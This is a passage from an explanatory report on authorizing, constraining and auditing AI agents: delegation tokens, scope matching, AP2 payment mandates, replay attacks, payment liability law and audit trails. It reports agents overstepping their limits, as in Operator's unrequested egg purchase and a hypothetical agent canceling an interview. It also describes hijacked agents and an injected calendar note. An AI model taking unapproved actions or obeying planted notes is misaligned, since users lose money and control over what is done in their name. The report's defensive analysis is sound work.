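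Attenuation also lets an agent pass on a token without narrowing its permissions. The scheduling agent could have passed its macaroon to the sub-agent unchanged, and the chain would still have verified.

Caveats also don't limit the total of separate actions. A caveat of "amount ≤ $100" lets ten sub-agents each spend $100, and do so repeatedly. Surapani and colleagues name "aggregation bounds" as one of the two main unresolved gaps in agent authorization. To enforce a total, some system has to keep a running count, as Blackburn and colleagues do when they reserve money from an agent's monthly allowance.

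*Bounded Agents* (2026) keeps such a count and also restricts combinations of actions. It represents a scope as S = (R, A, D, X), where R is the permitted resources, A the permitted types of action, D the permitted classes of data, and X the pairs of actions that an agent may not combine. When one agent delegates to another, the two scopes combine like this:

```
S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)
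```

The sub-agent gets only the resources, actions and data that appear in both scopes, but the prohibitions from either scope apply. If one scope allows reading and sending, and the other allows reading and deleting, the sub-agent can only read.

The result depends on how finely the system classifies actions. A rule against combining "read" with "send" would stop an agent from leaking interview notes, but also from reading Maya's calendar and sending Ben an invitation. Zhou and Zhang add that the design's guarantee depends on somebody having set adequate restrictions and on the system deciding on actions one at a time.

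#### Chains of three or more steps

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, April 2026) reviewed about 80 sources on the identity of agents and concluded that no deployed protocol can cryptographically prove which person authorized which agent to take which action at the third or fourth step of a chain. Researchers have proposed formats for this purpose, but the survey found no widely used token format that carries a verifiable chain of delegation, and no shared vocabulary that would let services compare scopes from one step to the next.

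A shared vocabulary is harder to create than a token format. To detect a widened scope, a service needs a rule that ranks "edit proposals" as narrower than "edit documents". Ibrahim and Li point out that such orderings differ between domains. Macaroons avoid the comparison by requiring every caveat to hold, but the service must still be able to interpret each caveat.

A chain can also span several companies. If Maya's agent uses a travel company's agent, which uses an airline's, the three companies may log the same delegation in incompatible formats. Otsuka and colleagues cite an industry survey in which only 24.4% of organizations reported full visibility into communication between agents.

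Better tokens would fix only part of this. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a hijacked agent can still present perfect proof that it had permission to open a database. They call it a category error to assume that correct cryptography implies correct meaning.

### Who chooses the scope

The simplest arrangement is for the agent delegating the work to decide that a sub-agent needs only read access. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) trained a main agent to make this decision well. In one case, the agent had to judge whether a reported boundary change was justified, so it delegated the satellite images, the survey measurements and the legal definition to three sub-agents. The trained model gave each sub-agent fewer tools and a smaller part of the workspace than the untrained model did, and still completed the task. This is a single illustrative case, and an agent that has misunderstood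 the user may still delegate the wrong task, with permissions limited to fit it.

Other researchers take the decision away from the agent, because an attacker may control it.

#### Matching a task to its scopes

*Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the authorization server decides which tools an agent's token covers. A trusted proxy records the user's request before the agent sees it and forwards it to the server. When the agent asks for access to tools, a language model on the server compares each tool with the user's request, and the server issues a token for the tools that match.

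To test this, the researchers built a dataset called ASTRA from 12 public tool servers, including GitHub's and Wikipedia's. They picked sets of one, two or three tools and had a model write tasks that require them. They paired each task with the correct tools and with wrong ones, mostly from the same server.

| Tools needed | Accuracy | Needed tools that the model approved | Approvals that were correct |
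|---|---|---|---|
| One | 96% | 99% | 93% |
| Two | 86% | 82% | 89% |
| Three | 72% | 57% | 81% |

The model mostly failed by refusing tools that the agent needed. If it approves each needed tool 57% of the time, and the decisions are independent, it will refuse at least one tool in about 81% of tasks that need three (1 − 0.57³). When El Helou and colleagues measured the combined effect of the decisions on these tasks, they found a similar false-negative rate of 78%.

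Judging from the figures in the table, wrong approvals also increased, from about 7% of the unneeded tools for one-tool tasks to about 13% for three-tool tasks, so an agent that kept asking for extra tools would eventually get some.

The wording of a task made a large difference. On tasks from Toucan, a public dataset, accuracy was 90% for tasks that needed one tool and 82% for those that needed two or three. El Helou and colleagues explain that many Toucan tasks read like a list of actions, each clearly matching a tool, whereas ASTRA's tasks only imply which tools they need. Maya's request to "find an hour" is more like the ASTRA tasks.

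Training a model on the available tools can help. *CAPMAS* (2026) used a small text model to choose up to ten tools from 3,176. The model selected exactly the right set about 91% of the time on ASTRA and another dataset. It knew the full list of tools in advance, while El Helou and colleagues tested theirs on tools they hadn't used to tune it, so the two results aren't directly comparable. At 91% accuracy, about 90 of a company's 1,000 requests a day would get too much access, too little, or the wrong kind.

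ASTRA also makes the question easier than it is in practice. It chose the tools first and generated each task from them, so every task has a known correct answer, which Maya's request lacks. Even a perfect match would show only that the agent needs the tool for canceling events, not which events it may cancel.

#### Deriving the exact operation

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes a way to authorize exact operations. It points out that even if a user says "transfer exactly $100 to Bob", an ordinary OAuth scope allows transfers of any amount to anyone. In the proposed system, PAuth, submitting a task authorizes only the operations that the task requires.

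Their main example is a request to check a Citi credit card balance and, if it is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from a Chase account:

1. The user signs the text of the task, so the agent can't change it.
2. Chase's own language model translates the task into simple code. Ordinary software then extracts a *slice*, which describes the transfer Chase should expect: a quarter of the balance, to the Citi card, and only if the balance exceeds $1,000.
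3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed *envelope* that also records how Citi produced the number.
4. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase checks Citi's signature, repeats the calculation and accepts.
5. If the agent asks for $301, or names another recipient, Chase asks the user first.

The system doesn't trust the agent at any step. It could probably have protected Maya's interview, because a translation of "find an hour" is unlikely to include a cancellation. But every participating service has to run a language model and read the full text of the user's task.

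Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks in banking, messaging, office work, travel and shopping. They also tested it on 634 improper calls that changed an amount or recipient, used an unrelated tool or skipped a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 calls and asked the user about them. It let 71 tasks run as originally worded without asking the user. The other 29 left out a detail or told the agent to look something up.

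After the researchers rewrote the tasks to be fully specific, all 100 ran without interruption. One original task told the agent to add a new colleague to "the necessary channels" in a messaging app, and the rewritten version named the colleague and two channels. The researchers had therefore already chosen the channels for the agent, which is the kind of inference that leads agents to make mistakes. Sharma and colleagues say they treat ambiguity as a separate problem and assume that the user reviews each task carefully.

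Even a specific task can leave the model something to interpret. In one banking example, the user asks the agent to "refund that 10.00 I just got from my friend". The code that PAuth derives looks through the ten most recent transactions and takes the first incoming payment of 10.00. If a stranger had also sent 10.00 that day, the bank might allow a refund to the stranger and stop to ask about a refund to the friend. Two of the researchers checked all the slices by hand and judged them faithful to the tasks, but they checked them only against the benchmark's accounts.

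#### Predicting what the user would allow

A system can also look at what the user has allowed before. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an imaginary assistant could share in situations involving health, finance, entertainment and other subjects. They built a model that predicts each person's choices from their earlier answers and those of similar people.

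The model was right 85.1% of the time overall. Without any earlier answers from the person, accuracy was 66.9%, and answers about one to four requests raised it by 10.8%. Keeping only the model's most confident predictions raised accuracy to 94.4% but left at least a quarter of the decisions without a prediction.

With 85.1% accuracy, the model would get about 15 of every 100 decisions wrong. The participants were imagining the situations, so a correct prediction matched what they said they would allow rather than what they would accept with their own bank details at stake. Wu and colleagues found that some participants gave the assistant more or less access than was appropriate, and a model trained on those answers will learn the mistakes too.

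Past choices are legitimate evidence of permission, since the law of implied authority also considers what a principal has accepted before. Other people's choices are weaker evidence. They resemble the customs that courts consult, but the fact that people like Maya usually share their location doesn't mean she agreed to share hers.

### When an inferred scope looks explicit

A correctly signed token can contain a scope that a model inferred. *CAPMAS*, for example, puts the scopes its model selects into macaroons. Suppose two of Maya's tokens permit "calendar.cancel". She ticked a box for the first, and a model decided that her request required the second. If the tokens contain only the permission and a signature, neither the calendar service nor a later auditor can tell them apart. The auditor might treat the model's guess as Maya's own decision, and the valid signature makes that mistake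 more likely.

The issuer could prevent this by marking the source of each permission. An invented example for Maya's request could look like this:

```json
{
  "request": "Find an hour tomorrow for Ben and me to go over the budget.",
  "permissions": [
    {
      "action": "calendar.read",
      "source": "selected_by_user"
    },
    {
      "action": "calendar.cancel",
      "source": "inferred_by_model",
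      "model": "scope-matcher-3",
      "reviewed_by_user": false
    }
  ]
}
```

An auditor who found a canceled interview could see at once that Maya never chose or reviewed the permission behind it. The company could also list every action that relied on an unreviewed inference and check those first. The authorization server should write and sign the labels, because an agent could mark its own inference as the user's choice.

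The calendar service could also act on the labels. For example, it could accept an inferred permission to read but ask Maya before accepting an inferred permission to cancel. *MasDrift* (2026), a test of whether groups of agents respect permissions, similarly divides permissions into those the current request already grants, those that need the user's later approval, and those the user never allows. If the model that checks the scope fails to answer, the test treats the result as uncertain, not as permission.

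Labeling an inference doesn't make it correct, so the user may still need to review it. A company could keep the permissions under version control, as *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* suggests. An auditor could then compare what the model proposed with what the user approved. If Maya had deleted "cancel" from the proposal, the version history would show the deletion.

PAuth offers a way to shorten the review. If a task refers to "the third email address" in a contacts file, the agent can look up the address, insert it into the task and highlight it before the user signs. The user only has to check the highlighted part, which is easier than reading a list of permissions. But highlighting shows only the text the agent inserted, so it wouldn't reveal that the agent had interpreted "find an hour" to include canceling another meeting.

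### The "hallucination defense"

In *The Hallucination Defense*, a blog post discussed on Hacker News in January 2026, the security engineer Niki Aimable Niyikiza argues that companies need signed delegation because ordinary logs let people disown what their agents do. The defense in the title is "The AI hallucinated. I never asked it to do that." In the post's scenario, a dispute arises three months after the event, when the company has deleted the prompts and has only "the analyst's word against the logs".

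In the Hacker News thread, which frontpage reproduces, Niyikiza describes a user who blames an agent for emailing a competitor and claims to have asked only for a summary of some reports. Niyikiza proposes that each agent carry a signed *warrant* limited to its task, and argues that the warrant would show who approved the actions recorded in the logs.

Niyikiza has a commercial interest in this argument. *[un]prompted 2026* (Handelman, 2026) lists Niyikiza as a senior security engineer at Snap, but in another Hacker News exchange Niyikiza describes building a system of such warrants at Tenuo, which stands to gain if companies decide that their logs aren't enough.

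Several commenters rejected the premise, arguing that people who use an unpredictable tool are responsible for what it does, whether or not they asked for it. One added that financial firms already have to keep records like the analyst's prompts. Niyikiza agreed about keeping records, but replied that firms should keep proof of authorization as well as logs of events.

The commenters may well be right about liability, since an employer often has to pay for what happens in its business. But the company would still want to know whether the analyst had asked for the email, to decide whether to discipline the analyst or fix the agent.

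A more serious objection concerns the warrant itself. In the exchange about Tenuo, a critic described a user who lets an agent read and send email, then gives it a task that needs only reading. The critic asked at what point anyone narrows the permission to fit the task. Cryptography doesn't help with that, and if a model does the narrowing, it could in the worst case allow everything.

Niyikiza accepted much of this and wrote that "Crypto isn't deciding scope." A person or a fixed rule has to narrow the scope, and any unlimited grant has to come from a human who signed it. The signature is useful evidence because that person can't easily deny having granted broad access. But if the warrant is as vague as "read and send email", the analyst who signed it can still say, truthfully or not, that they wanted only a summary, just as they could when the prompt was deleted.

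Niyikiza proposes starting each task with little access and making the agent request more. A warrant for summarizing reports would allow only reading, so the agent would need separate approval to email anyone. If the email went out, the company would have a record of who or what approved it. The record would settle the dispute only if the approver had seen the recipient and the message.

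## Signed payment mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

In February 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that works in its own web browser, to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". He logged it in to his grocery accounts and walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his phone showed a credit card charge of $31.43. Operator had ordered a $13.19 carton through Instacart, with $18.24 in fees and a tip, he writes in *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025). OpenAI had designed Operator to ask before any purchase, and acknowledged that the agent had failed to do so.

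Fowler's request shows that he wanted a search, not a purchase, but Instacart probably saw only a logged-in customer with a saved card. If he had disputed the charge, the card issuer would have had to choose between his account and the merchant's records. When an issuer sides with the customer, it can reverse the payment through a *chargeback*, and the merchant usually bears the loss. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's client alert, warns that merchants with too many chargebacks risk penalties or losing their payment processor. So merchants have a strong reason to want proof of consent before they ship.

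### Who signs what

Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to supply that proof. More than 60 companies supported the launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The protocol is now at version 0.2, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards, is taking over its development.

AP2 relies on *mandates*, signed statements of what the user allows the agent to buy or pay. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two types. A Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant, while a Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the payment companies. Either type can be *open* or *closed*. An open mandate sets conditions for a purchase the agent has not yet found, and a closed mandate is tied to one finished purchase.

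Users consent on a *trusted surface*, such as a wallet app, that no language model may control. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker and has conventional software do the checking.

The protocol links these documents with hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters a document.

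| Document | Signer if the user is present | Signer if the user is absent | What it is tied to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout (items, price and terms) | Merchant | Merchant | |
| Open mandates | Not used | User | The agent's key; the open Payment Mandate also contains a hash of the open Checkout Mandate |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | User | Agent | A hash of the checkout and, if the user is absent, of the open Checkout Mandate |
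| Closed Payment Mandate | User | Agent | A hash of the same checkout and, if the user is absent, of the open Payment Mandate |
| Checkout Receipt | Merchant | Merchant | A hash of the closed Checkout Mandate |
| Payment Receipt | Payment processor | Payment processor | A hash of the closed Payment Mandate |

Because both closed mandates contain a hash of the same checkout, a thief can't apply a payment for one cart to another. In a dispute, an investigator can recompute the hashes and determine what terms the merchant offered, which purchase the mandates covered, and whether the merchant and the processor accepted it.

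"User" in the table needs a qualification because AP2 also allows the company that provides the agent to sign with its own key after the user confirms on the company's screen. If the user later blames that company for a bad purchase, the main evidence of consent is a signature the company itself made.

### When the user approves a finished cart

If the user is available at the time of purchase, the process goes like this:

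1. The agent assembles a cart, and the merchant signs the checkout.
2. The agent drafts both closed mandates and sends them to the trusted surface.
3. The trusted surface displays the purchase. The user confirms it, for instance with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
4. The *credential provider*, such as a digital wallet, checks the Payment Mandate and releases a payment token for this purchase.
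5. The merchant compares the Checkout Mandate with the current cart. Its processor checks the Payment Mandate and takes the payment.
6. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

This explicitly authorizes one purchase. If Instacart had required a mandate, the egg order would have stopped at step 3 until Fowler confirmed it. But Operator bought the eggs through the ordinary website with a saved card, and AP2 can't stop a purchase from a shop that doesn't require a mandate.

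According to AP2, the verified mandates can serve as evidence of what the user saw, but that depends on whether the screen showed everything the user signed. In one of the protocol's examples, a user buys a $150 rabbit, and the confirmation data lists its name, quantity, price and total. A merchant's checkout can also include a return policy, and the user's signature covers the whole checkout through its hash, so a user could sign a "no returns" term that never appeared on the screen. A careful wallet company would display such terms and keep a record of the screen.

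### Running shoes under $120, this week

The other process is for users who won't be there when the agent buys. Suppose that on Monday, December 7, Leo tells a shopping agent, "Buy me running shoes under $120, this week." The agent turns this into two open mandates and must repeat back to Leo what it expects to buy. Leo then approves the mandates on the trusted surface.

The conditions in his open Payment Mandate could look like this:

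```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    {
      "type": "payment.amount_range",
      "currency": "USD",
      "max": 11999
    },
    {
      "type": "payment.execution_date",
      "not_before": "2026-12-07T00:00:00Z",
      "not_after": "2026-12-13T23:59:59Z"
    }
  ]
}
```

The maximum is in cents, so 11999 means $119.99. A complete mandate would also contain the agent's public key and a hash of the open Checkout Mandate.

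The Checkout Mandate is harder to write because AP2 has a condition for a list of acceptable products, each with an ID and a title, but none for a category like "running shoes". The agent might list 40 pairs in Leo's size from three shops. It could also omit the list, since conditions are optional, but then the mandate would cover unrelated products, such as a $119 toaster. A merchant that considers the request too vague can require Leo to come back and confirm.

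One of the 40 pairs costs $150 on Monday, with 30-day returns. On Thursday the shop cuts the price to $119, including tax and shipping, and makes the pair final sale. The agent chooses that pair and signs the closed mandates with its own key. The credential provider checks the amount and the date, the merchant checks the product against the list, and the purchase goes through. The shoes pinch, but Leo can't return them. He says he never agreed to a final sale.

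| Leo's request | What software can check | What someone has to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| "Running shoes" | Whether the product ID is on the signed list | Whether every pair on the list is a running shoe Leo would want |
| "Under $120" | Whether the total is at most $119.99 | Whether Leo meant the price before tax and shipping |
| "This week" | Whether the payment date is from December 7 to 13 | Whether the shoes also had to arrive by then |
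| Nothing about returns | No condition to check, though the signed checkout can record the policy | Whether Leo would accept shoes he couldn't return |

The agent met every condition that Leo signed. But it had to infer those conditions on Monday, when it turned his one sentence into two sets of them, even though AP2 describes its principle as "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action". The method for that step is outside AP2's scope. AP2 also defines no field for Leo's original sentence, so an investigator with only the mandates couldn't compare the conditions with what he had said.

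The mandates limit the damage. Even an attacker who had taken over the agent could have used them only to buy a listed product for less than $120. They also prove that the pair was final sale when the agent bought it, whatever the shop's website says later. They don't settle whether Leo's request covered a final sale. That depends on implied authority, as with the non-refundable fare to Lisbon, and the evidence for it lies outside the mandates.

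A company could add a condition such as "returns accepted for at least 30 days", but someone would have to think of returns before Leo signs, and the company would have to define the condition's name, format and method of evaluation. Under AP2, a merchant whose software doesn't recognize a condition must treat it as failed, and can then bring Leo back to approve the finished cart. That is a sensible default, since an unfamiliar condition leads to an interruption rather than an unwanted purchase.

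Goodwin describes a similar case in which an agent books a flight that meets all of the user's specifications but has a one-hour connection in which the passenger must clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an implicit condition. Goodwin advises companies to record how much discretion the agent has over matters the user didn't mention. In Leo's case, the line "Ask me before accepting unusual sale terms" would have covered returns without naming them, though a model would have to decide what counts as unusual.

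### Using a mandate twice

An agent or attacker can also make a payment the user didn't approve by reusing a valid mandate. Suppose the shoe payment succeeds, but the request times out and the agent tries again. The signature is still valid, so Leo could pay twice. Someone who copies a mandate from a debugging log could also try to use it at another shop.

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, studied these problems at eBay. They found that AP2 didn't require the receiving system to accept each mandate only once, or to confirm at the moment of payment that the mandate belonged to that merchant and task. They propose a verifier that makes both checks. For the first, each mandate contains a *nonce*, a value that the verifier accepts only once. For the second, the mandate contains a signed hash of its context:

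```
H = SHA256(task ‖ agent ‖ merchant ‖ scope)
```

SHA256 is a standard hash function, and ‖ joins the values together. When a request arrives, the verifier recomputes H from the actual agent, merchant and operation. If a thief presents Leo's mandate at another shop, the result differs and the verifier rejects the request.

In simulations, the full design stopped every attack and blocked no legitimate requests. A verifier that checked only signatures and expiry dates stopped none of the attacks, but this comparison is not very informative because the simpler verifier had no check that could have caught them. The results for individual checks are more informative. The nonce alone missed mandates redirected to another merchant or task, and the context hash alone missed repeated payments. The full design took about 3.8 milliseconds per request at 10,000 requests a second, so its overhead is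 not a good reason to leave it out.

The sample mandates in version 0.2 date from April 2026, about two months after the paper. In this version, a closed Payment Mandate must name the payee and contain the hash of the checkout, which makes redirection harder. Leo's agent could still sign a second closed mandate for another pair, with a fresh nonce, under the same open mandate. AP2 forbids this unless the agent has a rejection receipt for the first purchase. Payment companies may refuse overlapping mandates but don't have to, so Leo could end up with two pairs and a bill for $238.

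Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier can't stop a manipulated agent from obtaining a valid mandate for a purchase the user never intended. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a later security analysis, also considers someone who exploits gaps in the stored evidence to deny a purchase they authorized. AP2 doesn't cover how to store or retrieve evidence, so a merchant that deletes its mandates too early could lose a dispute it deserved to win.

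### Visa's protocol and the one from OpenAI and Stripe

Two other payment protocols would leave different evidence of Leo's purchase. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, a law firm's article, describes both.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in late 2025, lets merchants identify an agent. One signature proves that the network has approved the agent, another element links the agent to a customer's profile, and a third covers the payment credentials. According to FBT Gibbons, the protocol also rejects spending beyond the customer's limits.

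The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, uses a payment token that works only for one merchant and one cart total. The agent's model never receives the customer's card details.

| Protocol | Evidence about the $119 shoes |
|---|---|
| AP2 | The pair met the conditions Leo signed, and the merchant offered these terms |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | An approved agent acted for a known customer, within any spending limit he had set |
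| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The token permitted a payment of this amount to this shop |

Of the three protocols, AP2 provides the most detail about what the user allowed. A spending limit or a cart total wouldn't show whether Leo had asked for shoes, so a company using either of the other protocols would need to keep his instruction separately. Visa reports that it linked each purchase in its Agentic Ready program to a verified user's "explicit instruction" and secured it with a *passkey*, a sign-in key stored on the user's device. That would help with a complaint like Leo's only if the approval covered the sale terms.

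### What counts as an unauthorized payment

Proof of what Leo allowed doesn't by itself determine who pays. For debit cards and most electronic transfers from consumer accounts, US law starts with the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and its implementing rules, Regulation E. Under the Act, a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it, as *Mitigating Risks for Banks, Fintech Companies and Payment Processors* explains.

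Consumers are well protected when a thief takes their card. Someone who reports the theft within two days of discovering it loses at most $50, and someone who reports it later but within 60 days loses at most $500, according to *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, the trade group for retail banks. The bank also has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorized.

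A consumer can lose this protection by giving someone else an *access device*, which the regulation defines as a "card, code, or other means ..." (quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*). If Leo lends his brother a debit card for $40 of groceries and the brother spends $400, Leo generally can't recover the difference from the bank unless he told it beforehand that his brother no longer had permission. The rule makes sense for family members, because Leo chose whom to trust and the bank couldn't have known the limit.

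Lawyers disagree about how clearly this rule covers AI agents. Goodwin considers it largely settled that a user who gives credentials to a third party, "human or AI", is responsible to the bank for what that party does with them. The Consumer Bankers Association considers it unsettled whether someone who connects an agent to an account has "provided" an access device. The consumer may lose either way. If the agent is a third party, the consumer gave it access, and if it is only a tool, a bank can argue that the consumer initiated the payment. A consumer whose agent was hijacked should have a better case, because the access device rule has an exception for access obtained through fraud.

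Credit cards fall under a different set of rules, Regulation Z. It limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50, but use by someone with "actual, implied, or apparent authority" doesn't count as unauthorized. Leo's result could therefore depend on how the agent paid.

| Payment method | Can Leo call the purchase unauthorized? | What else could he try? |
|---|---|---|
| Debit card | Probably not, because he gave the agent access | A claim against the agent's provider |
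| Credit card | Probably not, because the agent had authority to buy shoes | A dispute over goods he didn't accept or that the shop didn't deliver as agreed |
| Stablecoin, a digital token usually worth one dollar | Regulation E may not apply | Perhaps a claim against the agent's provider; Coinbase's x402 payment system has no chargebacks |

Signed conditions help Leo less than he might expect. If the agent had spent $190, the mandate would prove it exceeded his limit, but under Goodwin's reading a debit card issuer could still refuse a refund. The mandate would be useful mainly in a claim against the agent's provider. Goodwin regards such disputes as the main legal risk, and existing payment law doesn't resolve them.

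### What regulators and card networks have decided

In January 2026, the Consumer Bankers Association found no specific guidance on agent payments from federal regulators or most states. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation E, had asked in August 2025 who should count as a consumer's representative when requesting financial data, and whether that representative should owe the consumer a fiduciary duty. FBT Gibbons points out that the answer will affect which companies can run agents, but not who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing.

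*Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's framework for agent payments to April 18, 2026. Companies that provide paying agents must register with Visa, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that match it and keep records. Mastercard has products for agent payments, but its public transaction rules didn't mention agents when FBT Gibbons compared the two networks.

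*When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, a newsletter from TinyFish, which sells web agents, quotes a Visa rule that makes cardholders responsible for an agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". Read literally, that rule would make Fowler responsible for eggs he never ordered, although the same rules also require defined payment instructions, which he had not given. TinyFish also reports that companies must keep order confirmations for 120 days, and that the public dispute guides have no category for agent purchases and no field for the contents of a mandate. A merchant with a complete set of AP2 mandates could therefore have no standard way to submit them.

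The Consumer Bankers Association argues that new legislation is unlikely soon and may be unnecessary. It prefers private rules that bind banks, merchants and agent developers, and notes that card networks already give cardholders more protection than the law requires. Its paper *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking* adds that clear liability rules helped electronic payments grow and that AI needs similar clarity. Network rules can adapt quickly, but the networks can also withdraw protections that the law doesn't require, and an agent looking for lower fees may pay through a system that never offered them.

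One argument for stronger consumer law is that consumers may have no practical way to recover small losses. In FBT Gibbons' example, an agent told to buy a replacement filter buys the wrong one at twice the price. The consumer may have no right to dispute the payment under Regulation E, and few people would sue over a filter. Participants at the banks' own symposium, including consumer advocates, doubted that many consumers could pursue small claims against agent providers, partly because online contracts often require individual arbitration.

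An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would widen the Act's definition to cover "unauthorized or fraudulently induced" transfers. That could help someone whose agent was scammed. It probably wouldn't help Leo, because the shop stated its terms openly and the agent accepted them.

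## Audit records designed for agents

AP2 has no field for the sentence Leo typed. In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose general audit records that start with the user's words and track the request through every agent and service that handles it. They submitted the first version to the IETF in May 2026 and revised it in September.

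In one example, a user asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be canceled. To ask for a refund, the user has to find out which of the three agents went wrong.

### Four types of record

| Record | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, replies, approvals and refusals |
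| Action | An operation, at the point where it took effect |
| Delegation | Authority that one party passes to another, with its limits |
| Authorization transition | A change in permission, such as a grant, an approval, a revocation or an expiry |

All records for one request share a *trace identifier*, and each record also carries the ID of its *parent*, the event that led to it. When the agent calls a service, it passes both IDs either in the web request or in the access token, next to the "act" claim. This lets companies link their records later without sharing a central log.

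Kühlewind and Birkholz want the user's software, the agent and the service to each keep their own records, because an agent's log of its own behavior can't settle a dispute with an outsider. A calendar service, for example, would record the request it received, regardless of what the agent reports sending. If the agent logs "created a meeting" and the service logs "canceled an event", an auditor can spot the contradiction.

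The user's record is often less independent, because the app that stores the user's words may belong to the company that runs the agent. That company could then control both accounts of what the user asked for.

An older standard can also express who acted for whom. PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, is a vocabulary for describing where data came from. In PROV, the canceled interview from Maya's calendar could look like this:

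```
actedOnBehalfOf(scheduling-agent, maya, cancel-interview)
```

The relation means that the agent canceled the interview as Maya's delegate and that she keeps some responsibility for the result. But somebody has to write that entry, and it would look the same whether or not Maya wanted the interview canceled.

### Reading one request from start to finish

Suppose Maya's agent starts the day with permission only to read her calendar and send email. She asks it to find an hour with Ben, and it again cancels her interview with the job candidate. It then has an email agent notify the candidate. The linked records, all marked "trace-51", could look like this:

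| ID | Time | Parent | Recorded by | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| int-1 | 9:00:00 | None | Maya's app | "Find an hour tomorrow for Ben and me to go over the budget." |
| auth-1 | 9:00:05 | int-1 | Authorization server | The agent may now change the calendar as well as read it |
| act-1 | 9:00:07 | int-1 | Calendar service | scheduling-agent, for Maya, cancels the 2 p.m. interview |
| act-2 | 9:00:08 | int-1 | Calendar service | scheduling-agent, for Maya, books Ben at 2 p.m. |
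| del-1 | 9:00:10 | act-1 | Scheduling agent | email-agent may send email until 9:30 |
| act-3 | 9:00:16 | del-1 | Mail service | email-agent, for Maya, tells the candidate |

If the candidate complains, an auditor can start with the email and follow the parent records back through del-1 and act-1 to Maya's message. This takes three steps through the records of four systems, and the auditor doesn't have to match records by time or guess which request caused the email.

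The auditor would also check that the agent received each permission before using it. At 9:00:05 the agent gained permission to change the calendar, and it first used that permission two seconds later, so the access was valid. The sample records in the draft show why this check matters. Kühlewind and Birkholz present them as separate illustrations, but they share a trace identifier. Read as one trail, they show an agent using "calendar.write" at 10:00 and the user approving it at 10:02. In a real log, an auditor would have to find out whether the service had accepted an unauthorized request or one of the clocks was wrong. The sample agent also passes on permission to send email, though no record shows that it had that permission.

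The auditor has to compare int-1 with act-1 to decide whether Maya's message covered the cancellation. Kühlewind and Birkholz make the auditor responsible for determining whether the agent's behavior matched the user's intent, but they don't propose a method. The records link the message to the action, which a token alone wouldn't do, but the auditor still has to interpret the message.

The link could also be misleading. Surapani and colleagues distinguish between two histories that matter for authorization, one of who passed authority to whom and one of where the content that influenced the agent came from. Suppose the interview entry contained a note from a stranger reading "Cancel this if anyone needs the slot." The agent might have acted on the note, but the record would still list Maya's message as the parent because the agent was working on her request. To discover the note's influence,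 the auditor would need a record of everything the agent had read before 9:00:07.

### Recording a permission that nobody approved

Auth-1 is the hardest of the six records to fill in. The draft's example of an authorization transition lists "user_approval" as the trigger and the user as the responsible party, but Maya approved nothing at 9:00:05. A model on the authorization server inferred from her request that the agent needed to change the calendar, much as El Helou and colleagues' system matches tasks to tools.

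Kühlewind and Birkholz list initial grants, additional approvals, narrowing, revocation and expiry as transitions. None of these describes a permission that a model inferred. If the server used the nearest label, "user_approval", the audit trail would record the model's guess as Maya's decision.

The field names in the draft are placeholders, so a later version could add a suitable trigger. An invented entry might look like this:

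```json
{
  "event_id": "auth-1",
  "trace_id": "trace-51",
  "parent_id": "int-1",
  "timestamp": "2026-12-02T09:00:05Z",
  "type": "authorization_transition",
  "previous_state": {
    "scope": ["calendar.read", "email.send"]
  },
  "new_state": {
    "scope": ["calendar.read", "calendar.write", "email.send"]
  },
  "trigger": {
    "type": "model_inference",
    "model": "scope-matcher-3",
    "confirmed_by_user": false
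  },
  "actor": { "type": "service", "id": "authz.example" }
}
```

The entry lists the authorization server as the responsible party and keeps Maya's message as the parent. The trigger would let an auditor find the unconfirmed inferences, as a source label in a token would.

In many cases there would be no transition to record. If the agent had held "calendar.write" since March, its permissions wouldn't have changed when it decided to cancel the interview. The agent would have inferred its authorization when choosing that action, and the draft's transition record doesn't cover such choices. To capture that inference, a company would need a separate record of the decision, such as the verdict of a classifier like the one in Claude Code's auto mode, together with the messages and rules on which the verdict was based.

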